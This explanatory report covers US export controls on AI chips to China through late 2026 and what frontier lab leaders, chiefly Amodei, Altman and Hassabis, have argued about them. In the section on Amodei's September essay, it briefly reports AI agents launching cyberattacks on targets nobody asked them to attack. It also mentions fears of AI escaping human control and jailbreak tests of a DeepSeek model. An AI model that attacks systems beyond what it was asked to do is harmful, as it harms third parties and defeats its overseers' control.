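# What frontier AI lab leaders have said about chip export controls on China

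## What do US chip export controls on China restrict, and how have they changed?

US export controls on AI chips forbid companies to sell the most powerful processors to China or require them to get a government licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, and issued the first broad set in October 2022. The US government has since tightened, loosened and again tightened them, most recently in November 2026. The companies that build advanced AI models and the companies that design the chips disagree publicly about how strict the rules should be, and much of their argument is about the details.

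### The chips and the licences

AI companies need advanced chips for two jobs, training and inference (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the many billions of numbers inside it, using huge datasets. Inference runs the finished model for users. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a graphics processing unit (GPU) can do thousands of those multiplications at once. The industry calls this computing power "compute". A frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable general models, may link tens of thousands of GPUs or more to train a single model.

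The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of these chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them using machines from American, Japanese and Dutch firms. Chinese companies such as Huawei design AI chips too, but China "still cannot produce advanced chips at scale", according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The US and its allies therefore restrict chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

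An export licence is permission to ship a particular product to a particular buyer. In practice, the effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve, while under "case-by-case review" they judge each application on its merits. A chip described as "banned" usually needs a licence that BIS will almost certainly refuse. The rules also cover some chips that never enter the United States, because the US claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. The restrictions on China also apply to Macau and to the other countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS calls Country Group D:5.

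BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100, for instance, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. At different times, BIS has also considered how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and how fast it reads its own memory. The table gives all three figures for the relevant Nvidia chips, rounded from the company's published specifications.

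| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

### The first controls, 2022 to 2024

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to export a chip to China if it reached both a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 exceeds both thresholds. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the same processing power but a link slow enough to avoid the licence requirement. The slower link is a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together.

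The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its 2022 controls in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November. The update dropped the link-speed test, so that processing power alone could trigger the licence requirement, and this ended legal sales of the H800. It also added a test of performance density (total processing performance divided by chip area), so that buyers could not get the same compute from a larger number of small chips. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS repeated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

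Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the new limits, with less than a sixth of the H100's processing power. But its memory is faster than the H100's, which matters for inference because a model rereads its parameters from memory for roughly every word it generates.

Under President Biden, BIS revised the controls about once a year, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The December 2024 revision added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

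### The diffusion rule

In its last days, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world. It worried that China could still use chips sold elsewhere, either through diversion (moving controlled chips to a forbidden buyer through intermediaries or third countries) or through remote access, where a Chinese company rents computing power in a foreign data centre without importing the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or "diffusion rule", sorted all countries into three tiers.

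The top tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips for use within the tier without a numerical limit. The bottom tier was China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, where the presumption of denial remained. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states, were in the middle tier. Each middle-tier country got an allotment of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

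Buyers could get more chips in several ways. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s' worth a year without a licence, and these small orders did not count against the national allotment. A company that met the government's security standards could apply to become a "validated end user". National status would have let it install up to about 320,000 H100s' worth in a given country by the end of 2027. Universal status, open only to companies based in top-tier countries, let the holder build in most of the world under a single approval. The holder had to keep at least three quarters of its AI compute in top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. American holders also had to keep at least half in the United States.

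The same rule required a licence to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, which their developers do not let the public download.

BIS never enforced any of this. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* noted at the time. Two days before that deadline BIS, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this left exporters unsure whether the parts restating older BIS guidance were still valid.

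### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration's handling of China itself was less consistent. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence. In July it said it would allow them again. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks Beijing more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and press for a better chip.

In December 2025, the administration announced that it would license sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and of AMD's comparable MI325X. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended the new approach, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which leaves Washington some leverage, than for the controls to push China into building its own chips.

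The terms followed on 15 January 2026 in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Those ceilings let in the H200 and keep out Blackwell. An applicant has to meet a list of conditions, of which these are the main ones:

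- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, or take factory capacity away from equally or more advanced chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers and blocks unauthorised remote users, and the applicant gives BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
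- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment, inside the United States, before it leaves.

The testing condition is tied to how the government takes its share of the sales. The more lenient review covers only exports from the United States, and chips going to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States before it can go to China. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, explains that a 25 percent tariff applies to imports of certain advanced chips not intended for American use. The tariff took effect on the same day as the rule. Critics have questioned whether taking a share of the sales this way is legal.

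Khawam estimates that the rule's 50 percent cap would let BIS approve exports of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Actual trade has been far more halting. Beijing first told its technology companies to pause their orders, then approved some purchases with conditions. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under licence, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

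### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

All these rules govern where a chip goes and who receives it. Suppose a Malaysian company buys Blackwell chips, installs them in Malaysia and rents access to them to a Chinese AI developer. No chip has gone to China or to a Chinese-headquartered company, yet the developer can train a model on hardware it could not legally import.

BIS moved against this arrangement with its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, at a time when diversion cases were drawing wide attention. By the bureau's own account, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an odd thing for a regulator to announce about its own regulation. ("Super intelligence"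 is the administration's current term for AI.)

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will serve a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP in total, which works out at about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, a small installation by the standards of frontier training. Data centres that work as a linked whole are counted together, so operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites. A data centre that imported its chips for local customers also comes under the rule if it later takes on a large Chinese one. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as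 those that choose what online shops and social media companies show people, saying they do not pose the same security threat.

The rule also now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt as long as the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore still equip its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor cannot.

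BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips manufactured abroad. Factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the new rule leaves them fewer ways to do so. Morrison Foerster says BIS also used the rule to make "contestable" assertions about whether earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers were legal, which could matter for enforcement.

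The November rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule from the regulations, including its licence requirement for model parameters. The controls the US government placed on AI models in June 2026 are a separate measure.

### The bills in Congress

The ban on selling Blackwell chips to China is BIS policy, which an administration can change without a vote in Congress, as this one did for the H200. Two bills would write more of the controls into law, and both are on course to be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December 2026. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. As of 4 December, Congress had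 not released the final text.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. The ban would last 18 months in the Senate version, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), and two years in the version that a House committee passed 42 to 2 in January, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). For less advanced chips such as the H200, the act would give Congress 30 days to block a licence, though in practice that would take enough votes to override a presidential veto. The Senate version, which is heading for the defence bill, also covers Chinese companies' remote access to chips overseas.

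The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the version introduced in April 2026 would have barred exports to China of an important class of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. That version would also have given allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the US applied its own rules to their companies' products. Negotiators have since softened the maintenance provision, so companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so.

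## Why does Anthropic want tighter controls, and what has it asked for?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supports both bills, and it was asking for stronger chip controls before President Trump returned to office. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to surpass people at almost all intellectual work within a few years. He thinks that the country with the most compute will reach that point first, and that compute is the main input China cannot yet supply for itself.

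Anthropic also stands to gain from tighter controls because Chinese labs compete with it, often by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for slowing the race down.

### The January 2025 argument

Amodei (2025) called for "strong export controls" in a Wall Street Journal op-ed on 6 January, written with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. Later that month the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

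Amodei replied with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which starts from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better as developers use more compute to train them. In his example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent.

New ideas and better hardware make each of those levels cheaper over time. A method that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40 percent model to $5 million. Amodei says developers spend the savings on training smarter models, because those models are worth so much to them. This claim matters most for export controls because, if it is right, efficiency does not reduce the demand for chips. A Chinese lab that learns to do more with each chip would still fall behind an American lab that learns the same thing and has more chips.

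R1 itself came from a newer stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that succeeds. In early 2025, developers were spending so little on this stage that an increase from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a while, any lab with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model. Amodei expected that to end once the leading labs were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on this stage.

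### Was DeepSeek's model "on trend"?

R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, had reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Gregory Allen testified to a House committee that DeepSeek had reported using 2,788,000 hours of H800 time, which comes to $5.6 million at an estimated $2 an hour. Commentators compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. Amodei objected that this compared the cost of a single training run with the spending of whole companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he used for comparison, had cost "a few $10M's" to train.

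He then estimated what V3 should have cost if it had followed the usual trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be about two times weaker than the best American models on the scaling curve, meaning those labs could have reached its level for half the money. Multiplying the two, he calculated that a model eight times cheaper than American models from a year earlier would be "on trend", and he concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

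The calculation is rough. Its factor of four assumes a full year between the models, but Amodei puts the gap at seven to ten months. At the same rate, costs would fall 2.2 to 3.2 times over that period, which makes V3's expected saving 4.5 to 6.3 times instead of eight. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 should have cost $5 million to $7 million, which is close to what DeepSeek reported. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts. The rate is also uncertain. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated 1.68 times a year, though that counted only better algorithms. V3 was probably close to the trend and perhaps somewhat ahead of it, but its saving was far smaller than the several-hundredfold one that the comparison with "billions" suggested.

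### Why the number of chips matters

DeepSeek as a company had far more than $6 million worth of hardware. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that it had 50,000 Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. He put their cost at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American labs had only two or three times as many. If those numbers are right, DeepSeek had plenty of chips, and its success is weak evidence of what a lab can do without them.

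Amodei expected that building AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. At $20,000 each, a million chips would cost $20 billion and five million would cost $100 billion. He reasoned that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide even $10 billion, and that a million chips would be physically difficult to move. Controls that let tens of thousands of chips through could therefore still keep China from getting millions. He did not discuss remote access to chips, which requires no smuggling.

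Amodei argued that if China gets millions of chips, the world will be "bipolar". The US and China will each have what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and China, with its large industrial base, might put more of that intelligence to military use and take the lead in everything. If China doesn't get them, the world will be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the US and its allies might make their advantage last by using AI to build better AI. He called well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting that many chips.

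That is a lot to expect of one policy. The expectation depends on China's own chipmakers staying far behind, a claim Amodei supported only in a footnote. A spy who stole a finished model would also avoid having to train one, although running it at large scale would still take many chips. In another footnote, Amodei said the goal was to prevent Chinese military dominance without denying China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Chip controls cannot restrict only military uses, because the same chips can be used for science and medicine.

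### What Anthropic asked for in 2025

The only specific request in the January essay was a ban on the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China. Anthropic called for controls on the chip again in March, and in April the administration stopped the sales.

Anthropic then turned to the diffusion rule. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, urged the government to keep the rule and strengthen it. A summary, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), lists the changes it wanted:

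- Middle-tier countries with secure data centres could get more chips if their governments signed agreements with Washington to prevent smuggling.
- The licence-free limit for buyers in those countries, about $40 million worth of chips, would come down, because smugglers could place many orders just below it.
- BIS would get more money for enforcement.

The first of these would have loosened the rule for some countries. Anthropic also liked the rule because it pushed companies to build their largest data centres in the United States. The company warned that AI infrastructure could otherwise move abroad, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had.

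As evidence that the controls were working, Anthropic cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. It found that since late 2021, American labs had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese labs about threefold, so the ratio of American to Chinese compute was growing by about two thirds a year. Anthropic also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called the chip embargo the company's main constraint and said Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same result. This seems to conflict with Amodei's statement in January that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than its American competitors. Both can be true if DeepSeek had stockpiled enough chips for its current models but too few for the next ones. The submission failed, and the administration dropped the rule two weeks later.

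In written testimony to a House committee that June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) said that Anthropic's tests of its own models and DeepSeek's showed why developers need to be open about dangerous capabilities. He welcomed the government's plan to evaluate models from adversary countries, including China.

By the end of the year the dispute had moved to the H200. On 2 December, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, asked a Senate subcommittee to keep both Blackwell and "H200-class chips" from China, whichever company made them, and to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Chhabra had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, but he told the senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

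Chhabra called chips and the tools to make them the most significant "controllable factor" in the competition, but he conceded that China had large advantages elsewhere. It had added more than ten times as much electricity capacity as the US in 2024, and it produced far more science and engineering graduates. In chips, he said, the best American designs were about four times as capable as China's, and companies made them in roughly a hundred times the quantity. He also said that since September 2025 Anthropic had refused to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese entities anywhere in the world, which leaves it with little business in China to lose. The administration announced the H200 sales later in the month that he spoke.

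### From a lead to a slowdown

Amodei attacked that decision at Davos in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him comparing the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison makes sense only if one believes that enough chips amount to a decisive weapon. That month he also published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, and Semafor reported that its proposed remedies included chip controls on China.

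*2028*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. The company wanted a larger lead, and thought that better policy might lock in one of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The gap in chips was already far wider. An analysis the paper cites projected that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

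Anthropic said Chinese labs had kept up by smuggling chips, renting others abroad and distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. It said they collected these outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic asked the government to stop these practices, tighten equipment controls and promote American AI in other countries. But the paper does not show how Anthropic arrived at its figure of 12 to 24 months. That figure depends on how much of the Chinese labs' performance comes from these workarounds and how much from their own research, which outsiders can only estimate.

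In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies form a coalition to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. He called the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills a "good first step". He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

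In July, Anthropic was again pressing for tighter controls and said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The Chinese lab Moonshot then let anyone download Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, and some people in the industry blamed Anthropic for turning the administration against open models. According to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), Amodei responded that he opposed selling chips to China but had no objection to open models as such. His position has a practical logic, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but a government can still limit the chips available to train the next one.

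In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each lab, and companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress. He also wanted the US and other democracies to seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian governments.

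*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's view that democracies can safely slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, since those projects could otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). BIS acted on remote access two months later.

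Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" for safety work could greatly reduce the danger. That is about the lead Anthropic hoped to have by 2028, and well above the "several months" it thought the US had in May. So unless the lead grew or China slowed down too, American companies would lose their lead by delaying as long as he wanted. Even with a longer lead, if American labs slow down until Chinese labs catch up, they end up in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic wants to avoid. For the plan to work over several years, the controls have to keep Chinese progress slower each year.

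In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) favours coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei said in early December he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China.

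### Does the policy feed a race?

Critics think that trying to keep China behind makes the competition more dangerous. Bauschard argues that a large American lead could convince Beijing that it has little time left to act, and cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. He also finds the September essay contradictory, because Amodei fears that advanced AI will escape human control but assumes, when writing about China, that the AI will obey whichever government owns it.

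Amodei had addressed the race objection in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, saying that a lead leaves room for safety. Anthropic expanded on this in May 2026, arguing that when rivals are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. It added that Chinese labs were less careful, and that only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In US government tests using a common jailbreaking method, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

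This answer is sound but incomplete, because a lead over China does not relieve the pressure that American labs put on one another. Amodei accepts this, so his plan includes limits on companies in democracies and government help in setting those limits.

The harder problem is getting China to agree. China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof" that the US wanted technological hegemony, Stan reports. The foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher who was also distrustful. He felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race", and he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

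In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will never sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Amodei also wants an agreement, but he wants to keep the chip controls in place during negotiations, which gives China less reason to sign. The controls have not prevented all cooperation, since the US and China set up a hotline for AI incidents around their September summit, soon after Beijing's complaints. But unlike a slowdown, a hotline does not require either country to give up progress in AI.

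### Does the case depend on powerful AI arriving soon?

Chip controls can delay China, but probably not forever. Anthropic cited a projection that China would invest $76 billion in its chip supply chain over 2025 and 2026, and with enough time Chinese factories may make the chips that Chinese labs cannot buy. The delay matters most if something decisive happens before those factories catch up. Chhabra said this fairly openly, arguing that relaxing the controls would come to look like "strategic folly" if AI progress continued "on its current trajectory".

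AI progress has sped up since early 2025, when a sceptic could reasonably have expected it to level off. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* put AI's ability to improve itself at the centre of the debate over US technology controls. Amodei's forecast has slipped slightly, from 2026 or 2027 in the January 2025 essay to another "year or two" as of June 2026. That delay does little to help the sceptics' case if Huawei's output in 2027 is only 2 percent of Nvidia's.

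A narrower objection still holds, which is that if countries need years to turn AI into military or economic power, China could catch up in models before a 12-month American lead had made much difference. Bauschard points out that a better model does not by itself produce drones, factories or electricity, and Chhabra told the Senate that China's manufacturing and defence base was more than twice the size of America's. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new model's military abilities "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for hacking, which needs only software, but less so for drones, which have to be manufactured.

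## What have the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs said?

No other head of an American AI lab has campaigned for chip controls the way Amodei has. Most have mentioned them only occasionally, often when a reporter or senator asked, and their remarks tend to merge three questions: whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China, whether Washington should limit sales to the rest of the world, and whether controls can hold China back at all. These are separate questions, since someone can want to keep chips from China and still object to a cap on sales to Poland, or support a ban while expecting Chinese companies to get around it.

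### Sam Altman before the H200 decision

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote about the contest with China in a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024. He argued that either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power, and that "there is no third option". One of his four proposals was a "commercial diplomacy policy" covering AI export controls and foreign investment, according to Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*. Altman wanted Washington to clarify how it would apply the controls as other countries built data centres, and which chips those data centres could house. This request mostly concerned countries other than China, and he did not say whether the controls on China should be tighter.

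In OpenAI's March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed keeping the three tiers of the diffusion rule but changing which countries belonged in them. Countries that committed to using AI democratically could join the top tier. The middle tier would be for countries with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China. China and a few countries aligned with it would stay barred. These changes would have opened many more countries to large American data centres. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* also quotes Lehane asking how the US could use its exports and its lead "as an incentive and leverage".

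Two months later, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. He said that the US gains power when people everywhere want iPhones and Google search, and that it should also want the world to adopt "the entire US stack" (Brown, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*). The stack includes chips, data centres, AI models and the products built on them. OpenAI had proposed amending the diffusion rule in March, but the administration had just said it would replace the rule. Altman told the senators he was glad to see it go, though he accepted that some limits would still be needed.

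Altman also had a business reason to do so. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build data centres abroad. His testimony gave him a chance to promote it, as Goldman (2025) notes in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*. Two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, so a gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them, more than twice as many as the diffusion rule would have let even a company with national approval install there.

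Altman expressed doubt that export controls on China work at a dinner with reporters in San Francisco on 14 August 2025 (date from Buntz, 2025, *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China*). Asked whether it would be reassuring if fewer GPUs reached China, he said, "My instinct is that doesn't work," according to Newsio's *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat*. He explained that the government might control the wrong thing, and that people might "build fabs [chip factories] or find other workarounds". He added that China could probably build inference capacity faster than the US.

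Altman called his doubt an instinct and did not ask for the controls to end. He named both factories and workarounds, but his doubt is better supported on workarounds, at least for the next few years. Renting chips in another country takes weeks, and US rules did little to stop it until November 2026. A leading-edge chip factory takes years to build and needs machines that the US and its allies restrict.

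Altman's view is compatible with OpenAI's official one, since a weak control may still be worth having. But OpenAI is unlikely to be the strongest advocate for a policy that its chief executive expects to fail.

### OpenAI since the H200 decision

Neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have taken a clear public position on the administration's December 2025 decision to license the H200. Altman has spoken about China in more general terms. In February 2026 he told CNBC that the progress of Chinese technology companies was "remarkable" and that some were near the frontier (eWeek, *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’*, 2026). In July he again described a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI, as he had in his 2024 op-ed (Stan, *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, 2026). OpenAI does regard compute as a strategic resource. In a letter that year, it urged the US government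 to secure computing power for its own future use and compared the idea to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

OpenAI's formal requests on export controls became vaguer. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) compares their wording. In March 2025, OpenAI supported keeping China under "strict export controls". In October 2025, it asked the White House to loosen some export rules to help with AI safety testing. In June 2026, it proposed a federal framework with one line asking the government to "strengthen export controls", which didn't mention China.

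Stan's article relays a Politico report of 20 October 2026 that OpenAI had stopped pressing for the controls altogether. Members of Congress who wanted to add chip restrictions to the defence bill had been counting on OpenAI's help. A congressional aide said the company's officials "were with us on this" but that their position had become "a bit more fuzzy". A lobbyist thought OpenAI did not want to challenge President Trump. These sources are anonymous, and aides who want a company's support may exaggerate how much its position has changed, but the company's published wording had also softened.

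OpenAI's ties to chipmakers offer another explanation. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in the company in February 2026. In August it agreed to be the only chip supplier for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase. OpenAI does not depend entirely on Nvidia, and has been looking for other chips for some inference work, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026). It is also designing its own chips with Broadcom, and a 2025 supply deal with AMD lets it earn up to about a tenth of AMD's shares. But AMD also wants to sell to China, so the deal hardly makes OpenAI neutral on export controls. Altman responded to talk of a rift with Nvidia by writing that OpenAI hoped to be a "gigantic customer for a very long time", as quoted in Gallagher's *OpenAI’s Altman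 Says Nvidia Makes the Best AI Chips in the World* (2026).

The silence ended about three weeks after Politico reported it. In mid-November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was backing the effort in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips, according to Seyfferth's *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (2026).

By then, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had said a consensus was developing in favour of limits, and members were pressing for at least four bills. These included the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track where their chips are, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad (The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)).

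OpenAI's position changed mostly in how hard it pushed for export controls. It never publicly asked for China to get more advanced chips. It said less when supporting the controls meant opposing both the president and its main supplier, and spoke up again once both parties in Congress were calling for them. The chips themselves had not changed in those three weeks, which suggests that politics explains the timing better than any new view of whether controls work.

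### Demis Hassabis and Google

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said more about Chinese models than about chips. In February 2025 he called DeepSeek's work probably the best he had seen from China, but said it contained no new scientific advance. In January 2026 he told CNBC that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind Western ones. He said Chinese labs had not yet shown they could invent something beyond the frontier, and he attributed this more to research culture than to restrictions on technology.

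Hassabis's view is quite different from Amodei's, which is that compute decides the race. If Hassabis is right, a Chinese lab with plenty of chips might still follow rather than lead. But being a few months behind would be enough for most of the military uses that worry Amodei, so the two could disagree about research and still support the same policy. Hassabis does not seem to have said clearly whether the US should sell advanced chips to China or limit sales to other countries.

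Google has said more as a company. In its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, it complained that Biden's export rules, including the diffusion rule, put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. It also wanted the government to give BIS the money and modern tools to do its job, according to the American Action Forum, which summarises Google's position as a call for balance. Google rents computing power to customers around the world. It also designs its own AI chips, so it has less reason than OpenAI to worry about offending Nvidia. These requests came from Google's policy staff and may not reflect Hassabis's opinions.

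### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

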